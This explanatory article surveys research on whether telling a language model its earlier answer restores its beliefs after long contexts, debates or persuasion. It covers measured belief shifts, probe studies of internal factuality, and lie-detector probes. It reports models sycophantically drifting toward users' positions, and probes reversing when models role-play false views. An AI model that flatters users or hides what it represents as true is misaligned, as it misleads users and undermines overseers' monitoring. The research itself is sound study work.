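# Prior-belief reminders in prompts: does telling a language model its earlier answer restore its original beliefs after a long context?

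## What is a prior-belief reminder, and what would it mean to restore a belief?

A prior-belief reminder is a line of text in a prompt that tells a language model how it answered a question earlier. Language models often answer the same question differently after a long conversation or reading task, and stating the earlier answer is an easy way to try to restore it. Whether this works depends partly on whether restoring a belief means getting the same answer or the same degree of support for that answer.

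Suppose a user asks a model whether it supports or opposes a ban on single-use plastics, and the model answers "support". The model then reads a long book of conservative political thought. When the user asks again, it answers "oppose". The user then asks a third time, adding the line "your previous answer was support".

The steps up to the second answer follow *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025). They asked six models 51 support-or-oppose survey questions, gave them political texts of up to 80,000 words, and asked again. All six models shifted to some degree. The reminder comes from *Beyond Sycophancy*, by Wang and Koch (2026), who presented moral dilemmas to models a second time with a similar reminder, but with no book in between. No published study appears to run the whole sequence and compare the final answers with the first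 ones, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of it.

### Context and stated belief

The context is all the text a model can use when it produces its next words, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and the question. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that a language model has no state that persists between replies, so earlier messages affect a reply only if the surrounding software places them in the context.

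From the context the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities. If the question demands an answer in a fixed format, such as a single digit, the probabilities at that position show how the model divides its support among the possible answers. Wang and Koch used a seven-point scale running from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". They took the log-probability ℓ of each digit and rescaled so that the seven probabilities sum to one:

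P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₇)]

A model's stated belief is this distribution over answers, and the term doesn't imply any inner conviction. Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, meaning the action or tool call a model chooses, from which an observer can infer a position. They state that neither measure has to match what the model represents internally.

When a company does not release token probabilities, the only way to estimate the distribution is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Wang and Koch did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 independent answers per question. A sample this small gives imprecise estimates. If the true probability of an answer is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and an answer with a true probability of 2% will be missing from about two out of three sets of 20 answers.

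Even when researchers have the model's scores, the percentage depends on how they convert them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, divided the scores of Google's Gemma 3 12B by 3.3 before applying the softmax, because that brought the model's confidence closest to its accuracy. With two options, this lowers an uncorrected 95% to about 71%. A before-and-after comparison therefore means little unless both measurements use the same conversion.

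Belief shift now has a simple definition, which Geng and colleagues supply. Let x be the question, y an answer, c the accumulated context and ∅ an empty one. The pre-context distribution is p(y | x, ∅), and the belief shift is the change

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c).

The same notation describes behaviour, with an action a in place of the answer y. A reminder r is additional context, and it restores the original belief if p(y | x, c, r) is close to p(y | x, ∅). If the first question and answer stay in the transcript while the model reads the book, then c already contains a reminder, and the experimenter cannot measure the effect of the book alone.

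### Three kinds of reminder

The simplest reminder is an earlier answer left visible in the transcript. Kumaran and colleagues asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a given city. They then wrote a second prompt that repeated the question and the model's answer, and let the model change that answer. In the comparison version, they replaced the letter of the answer with "xx". Because they built the second prompt from scratch, they could record the probabilities behind the first answer without leaving the model any record of it, which is impossible with a human subject.

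A prompt can also restate the earlier answer shortly before the model has to answer again. Wang and Koch's wording was "Note that your previous answer was X". They mostly combined this cue with something else. One study paired the model's real earlier answer with an argument for a different position, and another attributed to the model an answer it had never preferred. Some control trials gave the model's real answer without an argument. These are the closest their design comes to a pure reminder, but no long context preceded it.

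People often call a restated goal or instruction a reminder too, but it repeats what the model was asked to do and contains none of the model's earlier answers. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models play customers in simulated retail and airline conversations and repeated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured how close each model stayed to GPT-4.1, a stronger model working from the same goal, whereas a test of restored belief would measure closeness to the model's own starting point. Because both the reminder and the measure differ, their results apply to beliefs only by analogy.

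How much information a reminder adds depends on whether the model's first answer is still in the context. If it is, restating it adds no new information, though the change in the answer's position and emphasis may matter. If the model gave the answer in another session, or the software has since cut the early turns to save space, the reminder is the model's only access to that answer, and the model has no record to check it against. Even then, the reminder only adds information about the model's earlier output and nothing new about plastics.

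### Restoring the answer, restoring the distribution

Some invented numbers illustrate the plastics case. Before reading the book, the model gives "support" a probability of 70%. After reading it, the probability falls to 40%, so "oppose" is now more probable. When the prompt also includes the reminder, the probability of "support" rises to 98%.

Answer restoration means that the model's most probable answer is again the one it gave before the context. The reminder achieved this. Distribution restoration means that the probabilities of all the answers are again close to what they were before the context. The reminder failed almost completely at this, leaving the distribution 28 points from the original, compared with 30 without the reminder. The model only weakly favored its original answer before the context, but now it assigns that answer a probability close to 1.

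KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of its original to its new probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the new distribution assigns almost no probability to an answer that was originally given substantial probability.

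| Stage | "Support" | "Oppose" | Points from start | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the book | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| After the book | 40% | 60% | 30 | 0.18 |
| After the reminder | 98% | 2% | 28 | 0.58 |

On this measure (with natural logarithms), the reminder made things worse, because the divergence was about three times as large as with the book alone. The exact figures depend on the order of the two distributions. Dongre and colleagues put the tested model's distribution first, which gives 0.19 for the book alone and 0.28 with the reminder, so the reminder still made things worse. KL divergence also suits token probabilities much better than small samples. If a model answers "support" 98% of the time, twenty sampled answers will usually all be "support". The estimated probability of "oppose" is then zero, and the divergence is infinite when the original 70/30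 split is placed first.

The two kinds of restoration can differ because the reminder includes the word "support" but not the 70%. Separate pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of p/(1−p). To restore the 70%, the reminder would have to shift the log-odds by exactly as much as the book did, in the opposite direction, but nothing in its wording sets the size of that shift.

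Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that leave the answer the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a "yes" whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Missing such a shift may be acceptable to someone who only needs a model to give the same recommendation twice. It is less acceptable if the probability feeds into a further decision, or if the model still has to weigh new arguments, since a model at 98% has much less room for doubt than one at 70%.

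"Close to the pre-context distribution" also needs a threshold. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, offers the most explicit one, for a related problem: whether models recover after a user has pushed a wrong answer and then withdrawn it. Shnaidman compares each model with its own probabilities in a clean context, averaged over 500 questions, and requires all of the following:

- the probability of the wrong answer is within 0.025 of its clean value;
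- accuracy is at most 0.010 below clean;
- the probability of the correct answer is at most 0.025 below clean;
- entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread, is at most 0.100 above clean;
- the probability of the top answer is at most 0.100 below clean.

These thresholds suit tests for lingering damage. A reminder can instead push a belief past its original level, and only the wrong-answer condition counts movement in both directions. If "support" were the correct answer, a set of questions that all behaved like the plastics case would pass the other four conditions at 98% and fail only the wrong-answer condition. A test for reminders should count movement in both directions in every condition.

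### Why simple re-asking is the baseline

A model's answer can also change without any shift in belief. If a model samples its reply from a 70/30 distribution, two independent askings will produce different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). After the book, when the probability of "support" is 40%, asking again without a reminder will produce "support" in about 40% of trials. If the first answer was "support" and it returns at the same rate with a reminder, the reminder has had no measurable effect. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to compare answers with and without the reminder after the same context.

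*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applies this logic to systems that answer from a growing collection of documents. The audit repeats each question with the collection unchanged to measure how much the answers disagree, and attributes only disagreement beyond that level to the new documents.

Repeating the identical prompt is still not enough, because a reminder also changes the wording, and rewording alone can flip answers. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence flipped 14.1%, so the first result is not good evidence of gender bias. In a separate set of 24 comparisons on medical triage, 14 effects exceeded the models' sampling noise, but 12 of those disappeared when they were compared with the effects of paraphrasing. The amount of new text matters too.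 On one triage question, the share of flipped answers rose from 6% when paraphrases altered 5% of the prompt's tokens to 14% when they altered 60%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures this instability as the share of questions on which a model gives at least two different answers across a set of paraphrases.

A fair control for a reminder is therefore a line of similar length, in the same place, that leaves out the earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues use a prompt which states that "xx" has replaced the model's original answer, and which also puts "xx" where other versions of the prompt give advice. They call this their baseline and attribute any change of answer in it to sampling and small differences in the prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed 35.2% of its answers in this condition. The questions were made hard by setting the two latitudes close enough together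 to keep the model's accuracy near 78%, so easier questions would presumably give a lower figure. A reminder study that used the same questions without this control could easily mistake these baseline changes, about a third of all answers, for a real effect.

The effects of conversation history and question wording are also easy to confuse. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied models that had answered a factual question correctly and then accepted a user's false correction. Their main comparison asked the question again in a fresh context and in the full conversation, but worded it differently in each, so they ran further tests that kept the final question the same. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, answered correctly in 42 of 46 cases with no history, but in only 23 of 46 when the history contained just the original question and its own correct answer.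 It may have done worse because the final question told it to disregard "any prior claims", and the only claim in the context was its own correct answer.

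## How far does a long context shift what a model says and does?

The further the context has shifted the model, the more a reminder has to undo. Geng and colleagues made the broadest measurements of this shift but did not test a reminder.

### The experiment

Reading political texts is one of four tasks that Geng and colleagues used between the first and second time they questioned the model. In two of the others, a second model tries to change the first one's position. In the debate task, the two models start from opposite sides and argue for ten rounds in any way they choose. In the persuasion task, one model spends ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a single technique: facts, moral values, social norms, empathy, or endorsements from respected figures.

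In the other two tasks, which involve no deliberate persuasion, the model either reads a long text and summarizes it or searches the web for material about the text and summarizes what it finds. Half of the 14 texts are conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and half are progressive, such as the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*.

The reading and research tasks use the 51 political questions, which range from gun control to compulsory voting. The debate and persuasion tasks use 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. Language models wrote the dilemmas from 39 principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. One dilemma is whether a city should let street artists perform with loudspeakers while a backlog holds up their permits. The safety queries are requests that one model in a pair accepts and the other refuses.

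To measure behavior after a debate, the researchers asked the model what it would do in a role such as the city official in charge, and a separate model judged which side the decision favored. After reading or research, the model completed a task with simulated tools. In one task, it worked at a border checkpoint, where it could inspect an applicant's file and had to approve or deny entry. The judge counted turning away an applicant with missing documents as support for stricter immigration controls. That inference is shaky, because a model might enforce a document rule whatever its view of immigration policy.

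### How many answers changed

Each cell of the table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
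| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its answers in debate and almost three quarters when the other model relied on facts. Claude 4 Sonnet changed about a quarter in both cases. These figures probably overstate how easily a typical opinion changes, because Geng and colleagues picked questions on which the paired models had given opposite answers. This favors questions where one of the answers was already unstable. Some of those answers would have changed if the model had been asked again without any debate, but the researchers ran no control condition to measure how many.

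GPT-5 changed its answer more often than not in the debates, even though by the end the context contained its own earlier arguments for its original side. So this implicit reminder of its earlier position was not enough to keep its answer from changing. It may still have helped somewhat, but nobody tested this by running the same debates with the model's own turns removed.

The share of changed answers is also a poor guide to how far support moved. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers in debate and 72.7% under factual persuasion, but its agreement on a separate 0-to-100 scale moved by nearly the same average amount, 29.2 points in debate and 29.4 under factual persuasion. Appeals to moral values changed fewer answers than facts did (60.8%) but moved agreement further, by an average of 35.6 points.

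Reading changed fewer answers, and the number depended heavily on the text. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its answers after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* but 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. GPT-5 changed 31.4% after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy program, but 2.0% (one of 51) after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

These differences between texts help to separate real shifts from noise. Random variation should be about the same whichever book the model has read, so if GPT-5 changed only one answer after Rawls, noise cannot explain much of the 31.4% after *Mandate for Leadership*. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the lead researcher Jiayi Geng, cites significance tests as evidence that the shifts are systematic. These tests are less convincing because, according to the paper's appendix, they compare the proportion of changed answers with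 zero. A proportion cannot be negative, so random changes alone could pass such a test.

The models' stated answers moved to the right after conservative texts and to the left after progressive ones, and the shifts to the right were larger. Geng and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' initial progressive lean, which left more room to move right.

Web research shifted most models less than reading did. GPT-5's shift was 13.5% after reading and 1.7% after research, and Grok 4's was 27.2% and 10.8%. Research agents tend to collect short excerpts and write brief summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, so much less of the original text ends up in the context.

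AIhub also reports that more capable models often shift more, but the results do not support a simple ranking. GPT-5 changed the most answers in debate but fewer than Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 after reading. DeepSeek V3.1 changed far more answers than Claude 4 Sonnet in debate.

### Where answers and actions diverge

A model's actions and stated answers often changed by different amounts. In debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its answers and 40.0% of its decisions. After web research, GPT-5 changed almost none of its answers but about a tenth of its actions. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can act on a new position without stating it, or the reverse.

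Part of this gap may be noise in the tool tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23.1% and 33.3% of its actions after each of the 14 texts, conservative or progressive. A model that chose differently on about a quarter of the tasks each time, whatever it had read, would produce the same pattern. Noise is harder to accept as an explanation for Grok 4, which changed 70.3% of its actions after Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative* and only 10.3% after *The Second Sex*. The averages for actions also need some caution, because Grok 4's figures for the individual texts average 32.5%, while the main results give 23.3%.

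If a model's statements and actions do diverge over a long context, a reminder could restore its earlier answer without restoring its earlier behavior, so a test would have to measure both.

### The effect of length

Geng and colleagues tracked GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet through 2 to 10 rounds of persuasion that used facts or empathy. The models' stated answers changed mostly in the first rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A stated answer that has stopped changing is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour has stopped changing too.

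To test the effect of reading, the researchers compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of text. With two conservative books, more text generally changed more answers. With two progressive books, a shift either appeared early or did not appear at all, even at 80,000 tokens. The researchers chose these four books because they had produced visible changes, so the pattern may not hold for other texts. Still, it suggests that the size of the shift a reminder would need to reverse does not depend on length alone.

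### Does the shift depend on particular passages?

A conservative book might change a model's answer on single-use plastics because of a few passages about regulation, or because of its general outlook. To tell these apart, Geng and colleagues used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find the sentences closest to each survey topic. They replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 with a placeholder and had Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 read the rest. The test covered six texts and ten topics.

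Deleting the sentences did not reliably remove the shift. Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers both after the complete conservative texts and after the same texts with 200 sentences deleted. DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7% for conservative texts but rose from 10.0% to 27.8% for progressive ones. The samples are small. Three texts and ten topics give 30 combinations, so DeepSeek's fall amounts to about three answers. Grok 4's 90% is also far above its average of 27.2%, so it shifts easily on these ten topics.

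Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from the broad framing of the text, not from specific information. Their reverse test complicates this. When Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, it still changed 76.7% of its answers. With 50 sentences it changed 90.0%, as many as with the whole text. In this case, the relevant sentences seem to be enough to cause a shift, but not necessary for one. Redundancy would explain both results. A book that argues for one outlook supports it in many places, and 200 sentences are a small part of 80,000 words. The embeddings may also have missed some important passages, since they capture similarity of topic better than relevance to an argument.

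A reminder such as "your previous answer was support" doesn't rebut any of the book's arguments. If the shift depended on one argument, a user could rebut that argument or delete the passage, and either would probably work better than a reminder. When the shift comes from the whole text, there is no clear argument to rebut, so a reminder is at less of a disadvantage. But the whole text also stays in the context after the reminder, so one line has to counteract all of it.

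How hard it is to reverse the effect of a long context may depend on what kind of change the context caused. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) links shifts in what a model says to changes in its internal representations, but leaves open whether the model is only playing a role that the context suggests.

### Newer models, turn by turn

Geng and colleagues mostly compared a model's position before and after a task. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tracked it turn by turn. A language model played a user talking to 13 AI assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. For a sample of conversations, another model classified whether the assistant agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused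 to engage after each of the five turns. The classification stayed the same across all five turns in only 31.5% of 289 conversations.

In most of the other two thirds, the assistant started out neutral or refused to answer and ended up taking a side. This happened in 49.1% of all conversations, and every other kind of change, including reversals, accounts for about 19%. Some of the changes are also noise. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the final verdicts matched in 79.1% of cases.

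The assistants tended to move toward the user's position. When the user took a side and pressed for the assistant's opinion, the share of assistants on the user's side rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the fifth. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, the share rose from 41% to 78%.

Nogueira and colleagues also ran a test closer to the situation a reminder is meant for. They took 200 cases in which an assistant had sided for or against a claim while talking to a neutral user, then started a new conversation in which the user argued for the opposite side. The assistant ended up on the user's side in 71.0% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, and in 59.3% when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Three of the assistants (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking) switched sides in only 6–27% of cases, and some of those reversals could be ordinary variation between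 runs. The new conversations contained no record of the assistant's earlier position, so a reminder would have added missing information, but the researchers did not test one.

Human users can also shift a model's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had about two thirds of their 266 participants debate GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose each person's view. The model moved toward or past the person's position by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, and by 1.48 points when it had personal information about them. The people moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively, but those who only read a fixed argument moved by 0.75, so the debate itself added little. Because the model was told which position to start from, its movement shows how well it kept to an assigned stance, which may differ from how well it would keep to its own answer.

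A model's stance does not always keep moving as a conversation gets longer. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models discussed 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and each model rated its stance from 1 to 5 after every turn. When two copies of the same model talked without assigned sides, their stances settled at a level characteristic of that model. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint.

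Ko and Geiping found no common pattern when they assigned models sides and paired each with a different model. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften toward neutrality, and some GPT models told to oppose a claim became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive. Dongre and colleagues found that drift leveled off in the conversations with goal reminders they studied.

Training probably explains part of this stability, because every copy of a model starts from the same weights. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares copies of one model that had sampled different reasoning before answering a question. Copies with the same reasoning gave more similar probabilities, but evidence from one copy still helped predict another that had reasoned differently. This is a much milder test than putting a book in the context, since the contexts differed only in the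 model's own reasoning.

### Do the shifts last, and do they affect later tasks?

Geng and colleagues asked their second question immediately after the task, and they say that how long the shifts last is an open question. If a shift faded once the conversation moved on, a reminder might be unnecessary. They also note that they tested only a few topics and four kinds of context.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change of stance lasts over a short interval. They asked three small models for their stance on 56 contested claims, presented an argument for the other side, and asked again. They asked a third time after eight unrelated questions and answers. When the argument cited an authority, GPT-4.1 nano switched sides and stayed there in 69.4% of trials, and switched but then reverted in 20.9%.

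Most of this switching had little to do with the argument. Without persuasion, GPT-4.1 nano switched its stance and kept the new one in 51.5% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 86.7%, more often than with any of the five persuasion techniques. Because the starting stances were so unstable, the experiment can show little about how long a real shift lasts. It does show that eight unrelated exchanges don't reliably restore a model's first answer.

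Jeong and colleagues then tested whether persuasion changes how an agent works on an unrelated task. Agents running on GPT-4.1 nano read either a persuasive argument or a neutral text, answered questions about it, and then wrote code or researched a topic on the web. Agents that read the persuasive argument spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites than those that read the neutral text. But agents that read neither text also took longer and visited more websites than those that read the neutral text. Web activity rose whether or not the argument had changed the agent's stance, and models that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger effects. The difference therefore does not seem to come from a new belief carrying over into later work.

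Stating a belief directly had a clearer effect. Instead of trying to persuade the agent, the researchers inserted text immediately before the web task that specified whether the agent believed a claim. Agents assigned belief ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those assigned disbelief and 4.3 for those assigned a neutral position. The inserted text resembles a reminder because it states the agent's position just before a task, but the researchers chose that position rather than taking it from an earlier answer by the agent.

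## Does the model's internal state shift too?

A model could change its answer after a long conversation while its internal processing still separates true from false as it did before. A reminder would then only have to change the model's answer. If the internal processing has shifted too, the reminder would also have to reverse that shift.

Researchers study a model's internal state through its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token in the context. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether an answer is factual. The most direct evidence comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, in which Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a factuality probe to models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, at successive points in a conversation.

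### How the factuality probe works

A language model wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct. After the researchers filtered the results by hand, "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "Yes".

The researchers ran each question through Gemma twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. Because they supplied the answer themselves, they could also see how the model represents answers it would not have given.

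The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to find the weighted sum of the activations that best separates factual from non-factual answers. They trained this probe on 90% of the general questions and tested it on the rest. Its output is a log-odds score, which is positive if the probe classifies the answer as factual and negative otherwise.

Their first probe failed when they told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and gave it two examples. The probe's scores reversed, with false answers scoring as more factual than true ones. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data, still labeled by what is true. All results below use this stricter probe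 unless stated otherwise.

To summarize the scores, they compute a margin. For each question q, let a⁺ be the factual answer, a⁻ the non-factual one, and φ the probe's score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1. The question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap after a conversation, it adds −3. If both scores fall by 4, it still adds 3, because the margin counts only the gap between them. This matters because one of the test conversations lowered the scores of both factual and non-factual answers. The margin is also a total, so it can stay positive when a few questions have reversed.

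### What changed during the conversations

Lampinen and colleagues tested two main conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centers in some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. They placed each conversation in Gemma's context as if Gemma had written the model's turns, and measured the margin after each turn.

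In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic started positive and became negative. For general questions it stayed roughly the same. The model's answers followed a similar pattern, as these accuracy figures show:

| Questions | No earlier context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
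| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly. The labels behind the consciousness figures are more debatable, because the researchers count the model's denial that it has experiences as factual. The general set includes questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Accuracy on these still fell by more than a quarter after the conversation in which the model called itself a god.

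The stability of the general questions is partly a result of the method. The researchers chose the layer where the probe best classified held-out general questions, and they included the test conversations in that choice, which favors layers where the general questions stay separable. The conditions did keep the same order at other layers, starting roughly a third of the way through the model, where factuality first becomes readable. But another method, which finds a truth-like direction without labeled answers, often classified even general questions worse than chance after a conversation.

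The margin reversed in a similar way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies.

Fiction had a much weaker effect. After a user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun and the model supplied one, the margin for questions about the story barely moved. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma moved it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Neither story is a good substitute for the political books in Geng and colleagues' experiments, because those books make sincere claims about the world. Nobody appears to have used a factuality probe to track how a long nonfiction book affects a model.

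The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from size itself or from the small model's weaker handling of long contexts. Outside the Gemma family, they reproduced only the opposite-day reversal, in Qwen3 14B. That model answered just 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no context, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a shift.

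The probe reads activations after the answer is already in place, so these measurements do not prove that its direction influences what the model says. A separate experiment changed activations just before the answer. In an empty context, pushing them along a chosen direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely, while in the consciousness conversation its effect stayed roughly the same. Any attempt to restore beliefs by editing activations would have to account for these differences between contexts.

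### How easily the shift reverses

Two further experiments are the closest thing to internal evidence about restoration. In one, the researchers gave Gemma a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin moved toward "conscious" whenever Gemma was in the position of the model arguing for consciousness, and back whenever it was in the position of the skeptic.

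So the internal shift can reverse within a single message, even though all the earlier arguments remain in the context. This is encouraging for reminders, which also have to work with the earlier arguments still present. But the script assigned Gemma a side and gave it that side's arguments, without ever referring to its original answer. The swing back looks like a return to that answer because the skeptic's position happens to match what Gemma says with no context.

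The other experiment added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user explains that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review the whole conversation for problems. In its reply, the model calls its earlier responses misleading and cites examples. Afterward, the margin for chakra questions moved substantially back toward the factual answers but did not rise above chance.

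The margin for general questions also fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticizing itself may have made the model less confident in its next answers. Both margins moved toward zero, the chakra margin from below and the general one from above, which is what would happen if the probe had become worse at telling any two answers apart. This could explain some of the apparent recovery on chakras. A control with a neutral exchange of the same length would help to show how much, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

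The added exchange also contains much more than a reminder would, including a hint that something may be wrong and a detailed argument against the earlier claims. But a reminder includes the original answer, which a general critique may not. A reminder could therefore produce more than this partial recovery, though the result suggests that one late correction may leave much of the internal shift in place.

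### A changed belief or a changed role?

There are two main ways to interpret a reversed margin. On the belief reading, the conversation has worked like evidence, and the model now represents different claims as true. On the role reading, the conversation has given the model a character to play, and the activations reflect what that character would assert, though the default assistant's answers may still be present somewhere in the model.

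Lampinen and colleagues favor the role reading over a change of belief, though some of their results fit both. Replayed conversations might work as well as real ones because the text sets up a role, or because text counts as evidence whoever wrote it. Fiction might have little effect because it gives the model no role to play, or because invented events are poor evidence. The argument between two models is harder to explain as a change of belief, because the margin swings from one side to the other even though each message adds only a little to the total evidence.

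The expected effect of a reminder also depends on which reading is right. If the context has acted as evidence, a reminder should have little effect, and reversing the shift would take arguments or facts about as strong as those in the conversation.

If the context has set up a role, a short reminder could have a large effect despite containing little information, provided it brings back the default assistant. It could also fail completely, because the character can treat the reminder as part of its own history. For example, a character who claims to have had a spiritual awakening can easily accept that it used to deny having one.

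A third possibility is that the model only repeats the answer in the reminder. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could remind the model of one answer and then ask related questions that the reminder does not mention. If the reminder restores the model's original role, many of the original answers should return together, along with the internal margin, whereas repetition would bring back only the answer named in the reminder. No published study appears to have run this test.

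### Is the original answer still there?

The role reading would have more support if a probe could find the model's default answer while the model asserts a different one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three models, including Gemma 3 27B. The researchers used short system prompts to assign the models 15 characters whose views contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a phrenologist, and collected about 100 questions for each character. They placed both the character's false answer and the assistant's true one after the same character prompt, and tested whether probes could distinguish the two.

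The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and values near 0 mean the order is reversed. On Gemma 3 27B, one older probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201 when both answers followed the same prompt. A new probe reached 0.900. Its training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day examples.

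The distinction between the default assistant's answers and the character's usually remains readable in this model, at least when a single prompt creates the character. Results varied by character, and the new probe reached only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

It is unclear why this probe mostly kept working while the one that Lampinen and colleagues trained on similar examples reversed. A long conversation may change the model more deeply than a one-line prompt does. The probes also read different tokens, the end-of-reply marker for von Klinski and colleagues and the word "Yes" or "No" for Lampinen and colleagues. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single questions and left long conversations to future work.

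A reversed probe does not show that the model has lost the original answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret value, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot separate the true value from the answer the game requires, because the two are always the same in those conversations. When tested on rival conversations from a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned the game, this probe was almost perfectly reversed, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

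The true value was therefore still readable. This is a favorable case, because the prompt stated the value outright and the better probe had about twice as much training data. But the same reasoning applies to the margin. A strongly negative margin means the activations still separate the two answers clearly, but in reverse order. Opposite-day training helps the probe separate what is true from what an instruction requires, but it may not help the probe separate what is true from what a character sincerely maintains.

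Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found further support for the role reading. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Charles Darwin, and probed how it internally represented false statements that the character would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible ether. System prompts and up to 32 question-and-answer pairs in the context changed what the model said but had little effect on how it represented the truth of these statements, though false claims that fit the character scored somewhat less false than other false claims on the same topics.

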